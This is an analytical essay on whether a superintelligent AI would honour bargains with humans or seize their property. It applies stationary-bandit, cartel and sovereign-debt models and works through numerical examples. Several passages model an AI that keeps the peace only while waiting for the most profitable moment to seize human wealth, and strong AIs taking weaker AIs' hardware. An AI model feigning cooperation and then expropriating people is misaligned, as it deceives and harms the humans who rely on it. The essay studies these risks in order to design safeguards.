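An AI that never paid people could still want them to be productive. In a 1993 article, the economist Mancur Olson compared two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will take whatever is left. A stationary bandit controls all the theft in one place and does better by taking a regular share, so that people have a reason to keep producing. A stationary bandit who takes a third of all output also gets a third of any increase, and so gains from spending on roads or schools as long as each unit spent raises output by more than three units.

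Thompson applies this reasoning to superintelligence, and it underlies the choice between moderate taxation and seizure described earlier. It implies that an AI that enslaved people might give them healthcare and education if that increased what it could take from them. The AI might also accept a fixed limit on the taxes it collects, because people who trusted the limit would invest more. The reasoning also implies that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some safety researchers favour, could make a powerful AI more likely to take everything at once.

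Growth affects this argument in the same way as the argument for trade. In the earlier example, taking everything brought 100 at once and then 2 a year, while moderate taxation brought 10 a year. An AI that holds back gives up 90 today in return for 8 more in each later year. At a discount rate of 30%, those later gains are worth about 29 if they grow by 2% a year and 160 if they grow by 25%, so the AI holds back only in the second case.

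Human-owned factories and data centres might well increase their output by 25% a year. But a superintelligence could seize and run them itself, so it would lose only what the humans had contributed. Olson's bandit, by contrast, could not farm a whole valley alone. Thompson addresses this difference in a footnote, saying that people remain worth taxing because of their comparative advantage, as they can produce zinc while the AI works on something more valuable. The argument from taxation therefore has the same weakness as the argument from trade, which is that the AI's interest in its subjects stops growing if the value of human work stops growing.

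Throughout history, the owners of wealth have depended on other people to work, invent and fight. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that capable AI and robots would end this dependence, leaving elites with an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income. Human elites may still feel some sympathy for their fellow citizens, but an AI that gave no weight to human welfare would have only an economic motive to support people, so losing that motive would matter even more.

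Carvalho also expects that people who have to compete with AI may put less effort into learning skills, which would lower human productivity. Thompson's ruler could pay for their education, but rapid growth makes this a poor investment. If the AI can earn 30% a year on chips and robots, each unit it spends educating a child who starts work twenty years later has to return about 190 units to match that. If investments earned 5%, fewer than 3 units would be enough.

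Thompson thinks the AI would have little reason to steal from people if it needed nothing from them, though it might still harm them through pollution or other side effects. He suggests people could pay it to stop, but it isn't clear what they could offer an AI that wanted nothing they had.

### Property among AIs

A third reason to leave humans alone is that AIs may own property too. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that such AIs would hesitate to expropriate humans because each would fear being next. Expropriation might also lead others to stop working and investing, which would leave less to buy. The argument is meant to hold even if humans do no useful work and live entirely off what they own.

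Assadi compares this with Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could seize it by changing the law and defeating Alaska in a war, but nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. In the AXRP episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi also described what happened when the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories after 1917. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. There was also a civil war at the time, so confiscation cannot account for the entire collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who ran the farms and factories, whereas Assadi's rentiers don't run anything.

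The benefit here is the security of the AIs' own wealth, so it grows with the AI economy. A high discount rate does not reduce its present value much, because if an AI reinvests everything, its wealth grows as fast as it is discounted. For such an AI, losing everything in thirty years would be as bad, in today's terms, as losing everything now.

Suppose the AIs could seize all human property at no cost and share it in proportion to what each already owned. For an AI that valued each unit of wealth equally, the seizure would pay only if the added chance of later losing everything was smaller than the human share of all wealth. If humans held 10%, the seizure would make every AI about 11% richer, and an added chance of more than 10% would be enough to deter it. If humans held 1%, an added chance of just over 1% would be enough.

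Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, doubted that the added risk would be large. He argued that AIs could agree to rob only those who produce nothing, so an AI that still did useful work would have nothing to fear. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs will become obsolete too. When better models replace them, they will be living off their savings, as the humans are, so they would not want a rule that allows the unproductive to be robbed. Rapid progress strengthens Assadi's argument because it brings obsolescence closer and makes it harder to ignore.

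Filan thought continued progress was plausible. Assadi himself suggested that upgrades might keep older AIs useful, and asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan gave a fairly good answer, which is that engineers can design an AI to be easy to modify, whereas the human brain did not evolve to be. If upgrades kept every AI useful, the fear of being next would largely disappear.

Assadi also argues that even if the strongest AIs are safe from obsolescence, they might still need weaker AIs, who could strike or demand higher wages if humans lost their property. Filan imagined a workforce of 60% strong AIs and 40% weaker ones, and pointed out that the strong AIs could seize the weaker ones' hardware and run copies of themselves on it, which no human conqueror can do with a conquered population. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy their own data centres first, and that some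 simple, repetitive jobs may always suit small models, so the strong AIs would have to build replacements anyway.

Assadi's reply about obsolescence works well against a rule that only the useful may own property, but less well against a rule that only AIs may, because an obsolete AI would still qualify. In response to this possibility, Assadi asks why AIs would divide the world that way when they could form coalitions that include humans, and adds that denying AIs rights would make such a division more likely. His argument is reasonable while humans and AIs own companies together and depend on each other. But the boundary between humans and AIs is very easy to recognize, which makes a rule based on it easier for AIs to trust.

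The argument also requires many AIs that cannot act as one. Assadi accepts that a single AI able to defeat everyone would have nobody to reassure. He thinks a sudden jump to that level is unlikely. He gives a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own programs, a 5–10% chance, mainly because chips and data could not increase as quickly as the software. Rapid growth makes secure property more valuable to the AIs, but it could also make one of them so powerful that it no longer needed to reassure the others.

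### What there is to seize

Whether a superintelligence could gain more over time by seizing people's property depends on what they own, and an ordinary house is of little use to it. Trammell and Patel describe cheap housing as a form of capital that gains almost nothing from automation. It plays no part in making chips, robots or energy, and much of its value comes from being near other people. Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. The value of these homes to an AI would stay roughly fixed or fall.

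Trammell and Patel expect the dividends from a broad index of shares, by contrast, to grow after automation, because companies own the capital that AI makes more productive. As those companies grew, an AI would gain more by seizing them. Most people have little of this wealth. About 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and about a quarter have no wealth or are in debt. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and publicly traded shares more than 0.9. An AI's potential gain from seizing companies could therefore be large and growing even if most people owned almost no shares.

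Human ownership of productive capital does not by itself give the AI a reason to leave that capital alone. Suppose humans try to buy safety with part of their investment income. Their capital earns 30% a year, of which they pay the AI 10 percentage points, live on 5 and reinvest 15. The payments then grow by 15% a year. To an AI that discounts at 30%, they are worth 10/(30 − 15), or two thirds of the capital. The AI could get all of the capital by seizing it. Paying 25 points and reinvesting nothing would raise the value of the payments only to five sixths of the capital. They would be worth as much as the capital only if people lived on nothing. Each extra unit of capital therefore adds more to what the AI would gain by seizure than it can add to the value of the bargain, unless seizure is costly, other AIs would react, or people manage the capital better than the AI would.

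Saving also determines how fast the human share of wealth falls. Suppose humans and AIs both earn 30% a year on their wealth and the AIs reinvest everything. If people spend 5% of their wealth each year, it still grows by 25% a year, but it halves relative to AI wealth about every 18 years. If they spend all their income, their wealth stays fixed and halves relative to AI wealth in less than three years. The human share shrinks toward zero in both cases, so we can't tell from a falling share whether AIs would have more or less to seize. Human wealth grows quickly in the first case and not at all in the second.

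Growiec and colleagues reach a similar result for an economy in which humans and AIs both accumulate capital. Even if the AIs fully respect property, the human-owned share gradually disappears. Differences in returns could speed this up. Trammell and Patel note that private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today, and small investors often cannot buy into these companies. If the best investments remain private, AIs with large fortunes and better information could earn higher returns than most people, as well as save more.

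Land and energy could make the prize grow even if people saved nothing. The supply of land is fixed, so if a growing economy keeps spending the same fraction of its income on land, rents rise as fast as the economy. This has not happened yet in many places. Trammell and Patel note that the price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They think land could become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world. Growiec and colleagues name energy, land and minerals as the resources most likely to cause conflict between a human economy and an AI economy on the same planet, though an AI economy based in space might avoid this conflict.

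An energy shortage is especially damaging to the AI's incentive to keep bargains, because it makes human-owned power stations and sunny land more valuable to seize and removes the comparative advantage that made human labour worth buying. A chip shortage would also make human-owned data centres more valuable to seize, but it would give the AI a reason to hire people.

The prize also depends on how much would survive a seizure. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people might make trade more attractive with a "dead hand" system, which would destroy resources the AI wanted if it took over. Assadi notes that computers are much easier to break than land. A threat of destruction would therefore protect data centres better than land, provided a superintelligence could not disable it. Yet land is the holding most likely to gain value without any effort from its owners.

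## Why the danger may come when growth slows

Trade with humans may grow quickly for decades, but not forever, and an AI that expects the growth to end has less reason to keep the bargain. Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. These agreements are usually illegal, so no court will enforce them, and any member can make a quick profit by undercutting the others. Members hold back because they expect the cartel to earn them more later than undercutting would earn them now.

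A cartel member, like a superintelligence that has made a bargain with humans, has to compare what it would gain by cheating now with what it would gain by continuing to cooperate. For the cartel member, both change whenever demand for the product rises or falls. The analogy is imperfect because the members of a cartel are rough equals who can all cheat and all punish, which isn't true of humans and a superintelligence.

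### Booms raise the prize

In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984; journal version 1986), Rotemberg and Saloner model firms that make the same product at the same constant cost. Demand varies randomly and independently from period to period, and the firms see it before they set their prices. If one firm cheats, prices fall to cost for good, so no firm makes a profit again.

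Suppose three firms each have a discount factor of 0.7. At the monopoly price, each earns 10 in a slump and 30 in a boom, and slumps and booms are equally likely. A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes the whole market, so cheating brings an extra 20 in a slump and 60 in a boom. If everyone always charged the monopoly price, each firm's future profits would be worth about 47 today. That is enough to prevent cheating in a slump but not in a boom.

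Rotemberg and Saloner show that the cartel does best to lower its price in booms. In this example, the firms cut the price until each earns 14 instead of 30. Cheating would then bring a firm an extra 28, which equals the value of its future profits, now averaging 12 a period. The cartel survives, but it gives up more than half of its boom profits.

The boom causes trouble only because the firms expect it to pass. If demand stayed high forever, future profits would be worth 70, and no firm would give them up for 60. Rotemberg and Saloner likewise note in their conclusion that firms might collude all the time if they knew demand would remain high.

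### Falling demand lowers the continuation value

Demand in most industries moves more gradually than this. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) assumes that demand follows a predictable cycle. In this model, the gain from cheating is still largest in booms, but firms find it hardest to collude in recessions, when demand is falling and they have less future profit to lose.

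Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, explains this by comparing two dates with equal demand, one when demand is rising and one when it is falling. Suppose three firms each earn monopoly profits of 10, 20, 30 and 20 in a repeating cycle, and the discount factor is 0.8. On either date, a firm earns 20 and can gain another 40 by cheating. It would lose future profits worth about 85 if it cheated while demand was rising, and about 75 if it cheated while demand was falling. At the peak, it would gain 60 and lose about 76, so the cartel is closest to breaking just before the decline.

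The two models agree more than they seem to. Fabra points out in a footnote that when demand is high in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms also expect it to fall. In both models, collusion is most at risk when firms can gain a lot by cheating now and expect less from colluding later.

Firms' incentive to keep colluding also depends on how long they expect a change in growth to last. *Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997) models a market in which demand switches at random between fast and slow growth. If fast growth today makes fast growth tomorrow more likely, the cartel can charge at least as much in fast phases as in slow ones. If it makes slow growth more likely, the pattern reverses. By the same logic, an AI that expected a slowdown to be brief would have more reason to keep its bargain than one that expected it to be permanent.

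Fabra found an exception when capacity is tight enough. Collusion is then hardest while demand is rising, because firms already producing nearly all they can in a boom cannot flood the market to punish a cheat. *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* (Knittel and Lepore, 2006) finds a similar reversal when firms choose their own capacity and capacity is expensive. A cheat loses only the difference between its cartel profits and its profits after the cartel breaks down, so growth in cartel profits does not protect the cartel if profits after a breakdown grow even more.

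The discount factor can fluctuate as well. Dal Bó (2007), in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, keeps demand constant and draws a new discount factor at random in each period. Firms can charge more when the discount factor is high, but they charge less overall when it is volatile, even if its average stays the same. A higher discount factor cannot raise profits once firms already charge the monopoly price, while a low one forces them to charge less. Volatility therefore lowers average profits, so firms have less to lose by cheating in every period. Three firms with an average discount factor of 0.7 can charge the monopoly price in every period only if the discount factor never drops below 0.6.

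### What real cartels did

Rotemberg and Saloner's best-known evidence comes from a cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when the railroads carried the most grain. Low prices attract customers, so the price wars may have caused the heavy traffic. But demand for rail also had another reason to be high in 1881 and 1885, when ice closed the competing route across the Great Lakes for longest. Ice closed that route for equally long in 1883 and 1884, but a price war broke out only in 1884, when the harvest was much larger. Rotemberg and Saloner also cite research on American car makers, who seem to have competed on price in 1955, when production rose by 45%, and colluded in the years before and after.

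Some evidence points the other way. Bernhardt and Rastad (2014), in *Country Cartels*, list studies on both sides and note that OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, had its two largest production wars in 1986 and 1997, when demand was extremely low. They suggest that members with fixed costs become desperate for money in bad times, so cheating is most tempting when demand is very low or very high.

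*Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) covers 524 cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and analyzes when 247 of them broke up. Cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high, as the theory predicts, but break-ups had no clear relation to the business cycle. In Levenstein and Suslow's earlier study of international cartels, *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, market interest rates made no difference, though individual firms' discount rates did. Neither study is a clean test of the theory, because both rely on cartels that prosecutors caught, and the prosecutors themselves ended many of them.

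A laboratory experiment contradicts the theory more directly. In *Collusion in growing and shrinking markets*, Abbink and Brandts (2006) had pairs of players set prices in a market that either grew or shrank at a constant rate. The players colluded significantly more in the shrinking market. Abbink and Brandts suspect the prospect of rapidly disappearing profits made players more disciplined.

There is some evidence that impatience breaks up cartels, but little evidence that they break up when their members expect decline. This should lower our confidence that a slowdown would be dangerous, though perhaps not by much. A superintelligence is more likely than a sales manager or a laboratory volunteer to work out what its future benefits are worth and act on the answer.

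### When an AI economy levels off

Suppose an AI has a discount factor of 0.9, or a discount rate of about 11%. The benefits it gets from humans will grow by 8% a period for 20 more periods and then stay flat. It has just received this period's benefit, so if it breached the bargain now, it would lose all the benefits from the next period onwards. The prize for breaching is always 15 times the current benefit, so it grows at the same rate.

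| Periods of growth left | Current benefit (today = 1) | Continuation value, in current benefits | Temptation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 20.1 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 17.9 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 15.4 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 14.8 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 12.4 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 1.67 |

If the AI had to choose in each period between seizing at once and keeping the peace forever, it would keep the peace at first and seize with nine periods of growth left, even though trade with humans would still be getting more valuable. By the end of the boom, the value of keeping the peace has roughly doubled, but the prize for seizing has grown nearly fivefold.

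An AI that can choose any date would wait longer. During the boom, waiting one period brings another benefit and a prize that is 8% larger, together worth 0.9 × 1.08 × 16, or about 15.6 current benefits. That is more than the 15 it could seize now. Once growth has ended, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 16, or 14.4, so the AI seizes. If people carried on as before, it would plan this from the start, because collecting 20 growing benefits and then seizing everything is worth about 23.5 today, compared with about 20 for permanent peace. The low temptation ratio in the first row is therefore misleading, because the AI is only waiting for a better time to seize.

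This assumes the AI's discount rate stays at 11%, but a slowdown could lower it. If growth ended because energy or land ran short, new investments would probably earn less, so the AI would gain less by investing what it seized. At a discount rate below about 6.7%, even a flat benefit would be worth more than 15 times its current size, and the AI would keep the bargain. A general slowdown might then be harmless, since r and g would fall together.

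The danger is greater if trade with humans levels off while the AI can still earn 11% elsewhere. This could easily happen if, as in Restrepo's model, human work stops gaining value while computing power keeps growing. Human-owned companies and land might also keep growing by 8% a period. The AI would then wait about ten more periods, because the growth in these assets would make waiting worthwhile, and seize them once they were worth about 32 times the benefit of trade. The seizure would come in the middle of an economic boom, long after trade with humans had stopped growing.

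### One bad date can undo the earlier ones

People who expect the AI to seize power when growth ends would probably stop investing in what they were about to lose. In the example, if what the AI could seize grew by less than about 3.9% in the last period of the boom, instead of 8%, the AI would do better to seize it one period earlier. If people foresaw that, they would cut back a period earlier, and the AI would again do better to act before they did. By backward induction, the AI would seize today, even though permanent peace would have been worth 20 and what it could seize is worth only 15.

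Something similar may have happened to the railroads. Rotemberg and Saloner suggest that once the firms could tell from the thickness of the midwinter ice that a price war was coming, they had two reasons to cut prices immediately. They had less to lose by cheating, since the cartel was going to fail anyway. And customers who could store their grain would wait for lower prices, so even a firm that kept to the cartel's prices would lose business.

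The three-firm cartel with random demand has the same problem if it cannot lower its price in booms. The firms know that they will compete and earn nothing in every boom, so their future profits are worth only about 12, while cheating in a slump brings 20. The cartel therefore fails in slumps as well, although the monopoly price would hold if every period were a slump.

A bargain is secure only if it meets the keep condition on every future date. Fabra uses this rule to find the critical point of a demand cycle, the date on which a cartel would fail first if its members became slightly less patient. In the AI example, the worst date is the end of the boom. With flat benefits and a prize of 15, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.9375 to meet the condition then. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would not meet it, no matter how good the early years look.

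A plan to cut the AI off once growth slows could bring the seizure forward, even if nobody knows when growth will end. Suppose growth has a 5% chance of ending for good in each period. There is then no fixed date from which people could reason backwards, and permanent peace is worth about 18 times the current benefit for as long as growth continues. An AI that expected to be able to seize everything when growth stopped would wait. It would also wait if it expected people to put their property out of its reach at that point but keep trading, since peace would still be worth 18. But if it expected them to stop trading as well, waiting would be worth only about 13, less than the 15 it could seize now.

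### Lowering the stakes in time

Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel survives booms by lowering its price, which makes cheating less profitable when it is most tempting. Humans could try to do the same by owning less of what an AI would want to seize. But a cartel can lower its price temporarily, while people build up property over decades and cannot shrink it for a single bad year. If growth never resumed, humans would have to keep owning less indefinitely.

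People would not necessarily have to become poorer, however. In the example, the prize can be at most nine times the benefit when growth ends. The benefit will have grown almost fivefold by then, so the prize could still rise from 15 to 42 times today's benefit. If the prize grew by about 5.3% a period instead of 8%, the AI would never have a reason to seize it. People could slow the prize's growth by consuming more of their income, or by putting more of their wealth into things of little use to an AI, such as ordinary houses. This works only if the AI's benefits come from something like people's work, rather than from the property they give up.

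Individual owners might still not cooperate, because each would prefer to keep the fastest-growing investments while others held back. Governments would probably have to tax or limit such holdings. The AI might not help either, because a superintelligence that expects to seize human property would rather the property kept growing. In a cartel, by contrast, every member gains when lower stakes keep the cartel together. The superintelligence would favour lower stakes only if people would otherwise cut back on trade and investment.

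The two sides could instead agree in advance that the AI will get more when growth slows. *Breaking up is Hard to Do* found that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to. Cartels already in trouble may also retaliate more, so the retaliation may not have caused the break-ups. To protect a prize of 15 after growth ended, humans would have to raise the AI's benefit by two thirds just as their own income from trade stopped growing, and keep it at that level for as long as the bargain lasted.

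Both remedies also depend on timing. The firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model all see how strong demand is before they set their prices, but a superintelligence would probably recognize the end of a boom before people did. If people could not tell when growth would end, the safe rule would be to never let the prize exceed nine times the benefit. In the example, that means cutting the prize by 40% today, while the economy is still booming and the bargain looks secure.

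## What a promise-breaker can do with the proceeds

The keep condition assumes that the AI loses every later benefit from trade once it breaks its bargain. That may overstate the loss, because the AI could use what it seized to buy or make some of what trade would have provided. If it could replace all of it, the AI would lose nothing when humans refused to deal with it again.

Economists have studied this problem most closely in lending to governments. A foreign bank cannot seize a country's taxes, so governments must have some other reason to repay. In 1981, Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz suggested that governments repay to protect their reputations, because a government that defaults cannot borrow again, and it will want loans when its economy does badly. Humans who cannot punish a superintelligence could similarly threaten to stop dealing with it.

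### Why losing credit is a weak threat

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, showed that under fairly general conditions the threat of losing access to future loans cannot support any lending to a small country. In their model, the country borrows at a given world interest rate. If it defaults, nobody lends to it again, but it can still save abroad.

Suppose a country's harvests alternate between good and bad, and the interest rate is 5%. At the start of each good year the country owes 100. It pays 47.4, and the remaining 52.6 grows to 55.2 by the bad year. It then borrows another 40 to buy food, which raises the debt to 95.2, and interest brings it back to 100 by the next good year.

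Suppose the country defaults at the start of a good year. Instead of paying its creditors 47.4, it deposits 38.1 abroad. A year later the deposit has grown to 40, which pays for the same food. The country can repeat this forever, and it has an extra 9.3 to spend in every good year. Those extra amounts are worth 100 today, exactly the debt it refused to pay.

Lenders who understand this won't lend 100. They won't lend 10 or 1 either, because the same plan works at any scale.

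A real debt would rise and fall less regularly. But it could not grow as fast as the interest rate forever, because it would eventually exceed everything the country could ever earn. So at some date the debt, discounted at the interest rate, must reach a level it never reaches again. From then on the country's repayments are worth more than its new loans, so it does better to default and put part of the money it would have repaid into a fund for bad years.

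No savings account protects against every misfortune, but Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis (2021) argue in *Sustainable debt* that the country's loans were equally limited before it defaulted, so this gives it no extra reason to repay. The original proof also did not cover a country whose output might grow without limit. Martins-da-Rocha and Vailakis extended it to that case in *On the Sovereign Debt Paradox*. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lending must rest on direct sanctions, such as interference with a defaulter's trade.

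For an AI, the argument changes what belongs in the benefit flow. A country may value its loans very highly, since they pay for food after a bad harvest, and still lose nothing when they stop if its savings can do the same job. Likewise, an AI might get half its computing power from human-owned data centres and keep all of it after seizing them. If the AI could replace a benefit at a higher cost, only the extra cost should count. (The return that the AI could earn on seized assets is not a further reason to breach, because the discount rate r already includes it.)

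### When the interest rate is no higher than growth

Bulow and Rogoff assume that the interest rate (r) is higher than the growth rate of the debtor's income (g). If it is lower, a debt can become a source of income for the debtor. Suppose a debtor owes 100 and lenders let the debt grow in line with the debtor's income. If r is 5% and g is 2%, the debtor owes 5 in interest, borrows another 2, and pays a net 3. If the rates are swapped, the debtor owes 2, borrows another 5, and receives a net 3.

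| Interest rate (r) | Growth of income and debt (g) | Interest due | New borrowing | Net payment by debtor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 5% | 5% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2% | 5% | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 30% | 25% | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 30% | 2% | 30 | 2 | 28 |

Suppose a debt of 100 grows in line with the debtor's income. At 5% interest and 2% growth, the net payments start at 3 a year and grow by 2% a year, so their present value is 3/(0.05 − 0.02), or 100, which the debtor gains by defaulting. At 2% interest and 5% growth, the debtor would borrow 3 more than it paid in interest in the first year, and defaulting would end that growing income. Saving would be a poor substitute for borrowing, because keeping savings of 100 constant relative to income would require adding 3 in the first year. Growth has this effect only when it exceeds the interest rate. At 25% growth and 30% interest, the debtor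 still pays a net 5 in the first year.

Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2006), in *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt*, explain how the interest rate could fall that low. In their model, nobody can commit to repaying. Anyone who defaults loses the right to borrow but can still lend. There are two groups of people, and each has a high income in the years when the other has a low one.

Suppose people earn 15 in good years and 4 in bad ones, apart from growth, and have a discount factor of 0.9. Without loans, they would consume what they earn. With loans that nobody enforces, they consume 10 in good years and 9 in bad ones. Each year, the people with high incomes hand over 5 in repayments and new loans, and the interest rate equals the growth rate.

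The interest rate settles there because nobody can commit to repaying. If it were higher, people deep in debt would default, so lenders would cut their debt limits. People with high incomes would then have few safe borrowers to lend to and would accept a lower return. The rate falls until a debtor at the limit is just willing to repay. Hellwig and Lorenzoni prove that, without uncertainty, a debtor is just willing to repay when debt limits grow at the interest rate, so that a new loan can cover the whole of an old debt. If the limits grow faster, the debtor strictly prefers to repay.

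These debts depend on people's confidence in future lending, and the same economy has another equilibrium in which nobody lends. Hellwig and Lorenzoni also show that the loans serve the same function as paper money, which people accept only because they expect others to accept it later.

Somebody's income has to grow at least as fast as the interest rate, but it need not be the debtor's. *Self-Enforcing Debt, Reputation, and the Role of Interest Rates* (Martins-da-Rocha and Vailakis, 2014) gives an example in which a slower-growing country can still borrow because it acts as a financial intermediary for others.

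A booming AI economy seems unlikely to meet this condition. The goods in Hellwig and Lorenzoni's model cannot be stored or invested, so people who want to save have to lend, even at a poor rate. An AI that could build chip factories returning 30% a year would not lend at 5%, and if it seized human property, it could invest the proceeds at 30% too. Faster growth may also raise the interest rate, as the Ramsey rule implies. The rate might fall after good investments ran out, but human claims would probably be growing slowly by then as well.

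### Rates that sometimes fall below growth

Interest rates on safe government bonds have often been below growth rates. *Sovereign debt crises and low interest rates* (Bloise and Vailakis, 2024) compares German bond yields with growth in Italy, Portugal and Spain, and makes similar comparisons for Japan and several Latin American countries. Over recent decades, growth exceeded the safe rate in some periods and fell below it in others.

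Bloise and colleagues show that reputation alone can support lending in such conditions, even if the interest rate is above growth on average. In their example, income doesn't grow, and the interest rate is equally likely to be positive or negative each period. Suppose a bond that will pay 100 next period sells for 81 when the rate is positive and 129 when it is negative. The average interest rate is then about 0.5%. A debtor who keeps the debt at 100 pays 19 when the rate is positive and receives 29 when it is negative.

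The debtor therefore gains 5 a period on average. With a discount factor of 0.8, all future gains together are worth 20 today. That is more than the 19 due in a bad period, so the debtor pays, provided the debt is small relative to income. Larger repayments hurt more, and above a certain debt the debtor does better by defaulting.

The savings plan that undermined Bulow and Rogoff's loans works badly here because savings shrink whenever the rate is negative, and a long enough run of negative rates could use up almost any fund. The debtor in the example is also too impatient to save. Neither condition applies to an AI that reinvests everything at a high return. For such an AI, the relevant rate is the return on what it seized rather than the yield on safe bonds, and that return could stay far above growth.

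Low rates also make lending more vulnerable to panic. Bloise and Vailakis find that if interest rates stay above growth in the long run, a country's ability to repay determines whether it defaults. If rates sometimes fall below growth, creditors' fears can cause a default that would not otherwise happen, unless the punishment is severe even for a small default.

### A small loss that lasts

A default can also do lasting damage to the defaulter's economy, for example by disrupting imports or domestic banks. In the 2014 paper, Martins-da-Rocha and Vailakis add such a loss to Hellwig and Lorenzoni's model. After a default, a country loses a fraction λ (lambda) of its output forever, as well as its access to loans. However small λ is, lending continues with an interest rate above the growth rate. If a country's output is Y and both rates are constant, it can borrow up to

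λY / (r − g)

which is the present value of the loss. With the incomes of 15 and 4 and a loss of 1%, the interest rate settles about 3.8 percentage points above growth, and people with high incomes hand over about 5.2 a year. With a loss of 0.1%, the gap between the rates is only about 0.4 points, but they still hand over about 5.0. A loss ten times smaller supports nearly as much lending because the interest rate falls.

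Bulow and Rogoff had allowed for such losses, but thought that lending would then depend entirely on them. Martins-da-Rocha and Vailakis argue that reputation still supports some of the lending. As λ approaches zero, the amount that a country would pay just to avoid the loss of output also approaches zero, but the debt it can sustain does not, so the threat of losing credit must support part of that debt.

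If the interest rate can't adjust, a small loss gives less protection. Suppose output is 100 and the loss is 1%. If r is 5% and output grows by 2% a year, the formula gives a debt limit of 33. If r is 30%, the limit is 3.6 when output grows by 2% a year and 20 when it grows by 25%. In a fast-growing AI economy, the loss therefore has to grow with the economy to protect much human property.

Martins-da-Rocha, Phan and Vailakis (2022), in *Pecuniary Externalities in Competitive Economies with Limited Pledgeability*, prove that if a default permanently destroys some share of a debtor's income, say 1%, the debtor can borrow as much as if creditors could seize an asset that produces that share. People might therefore not need the power to take anything back from an AI, as long as a breach destroyed something of lasting value to it.

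### Human wealth as a debt

People who own shares, bonds or land in an economy run by AIs are in effect its creditors. The AIs do the work and pay them dividends, interest and rent. Suppose these claims are worth 100 and earn 30% a year, and people spend 5 and reinvest 25. The AIs' net payments start at 5 and grow by 25% a year, so they are worth 5/(0.30 − 0.25), or 100. If people instead spend 28 and reinvest 2, the payments grow by 2% a year and are worth 28/(0.30 − 0.02), also 100. The AIs would save the full value of the claims by refusing to honour them, however much people reinvested.

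The exception would be if people reinvested everything forever. Their claims would grow at the rate of interest, as in Hellwig and Lorenzoni's model, and the AIs would never have to pay anything. But people would never spend any of their wealth.

The AIs would gain from honouring the claims only if people lent them more each year than the AIs paid out. People could do that from their wages, but those who live off their investments have no other income to lend. So if human work loses its value, people can no longer give the AIs this reason to repay them.

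A superintelligence may also not need human credit. Countries in these models borrow to get through bad years. An AI with a large and varied income might have few bad years, and it could save for them or borrow from other AIs. Dwarkesh argues in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that early AIs will need people because people own the computers, factories and power supplies. AI-run companies could build their own in the desert, but they would grow much faster by leasing existing ones, so an AI that cut itself off would fall behind. This gives an AI a good reason to stay in the human economy, but a weaker reason not to seize the factories once it is strong enough to run and defend them.

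A small lasting loss seems a more promising reason for restraint. Assadi expects that AIs would damage trust in property if they expropriated humans, which could cause such a loss. Suppose AIs own everything that humans don't, reinvest all their income and earn 30% a year. If a seizure permanently reduced their output by 1%, their return would fall to 29.7%. They would be richer at first, but slower growth would eventually cancel the gain.

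| Human share of all wealth | AIs' immediate gain from seizure | Years until a 1% loss of output cancels it | Years until a 0.1% loss cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 46 | 456 |
| 1% | 1% | 4.4 | 44 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Suppose an AI's wealth grows 30% a year, and seizing the 10% share held by humans would slow that growth. An AI that cared about its wealth a century from now would leave the human share alone to avoid a 1% cut in its growth rate (from 30% to 29.7%), but not to avoid a 0.1% cut (to 29.97%). The smaller cut would take 456 years to outweigh the gain from seizing the share. Even an AI that looked that far ahead could not count on 30% growth lasting that long, because physical limits would probably end it much sooner.

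The protection also depends on the loss being permanent. If trust recovered after ten years, a 1% loss of output would leave the AIs only about 2.3% poorer, far less than the 11% they had gained. Superintelligent AIs might restore trust quickly by designing better ways to check on one another.

A smaller seizure might also cause a smaller loss. Bloise and Vailakis cite historical evidence that the damage from a government default grows in proportion to the amount left unpaid. If seizing 10% of all wealth reduced AIs' output by 1% and seizing 1% reduced it by 0.1%, the gain would last about 45 years in either case. A shrinking human share would then make people no safer, because it protects them only if a small theft damages the AIs' trust in property nearly as much as a large one.

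## Starting small: raising the stakes step by step

In the bargains described so far, the economy sets the stakes, and people can do little more than slow the stakes' growth. In ordinary life, people often choose the stakes themselves and start low. Microlenders give new borrowers very small loans and lend more to those who repay, as Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) note in *Building trust*. Countries usually reduce their weapons in stages, because a country that made a large cut all at once would face disaster if the other side broke its word. The economist Joel Watson gives this example in a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants.

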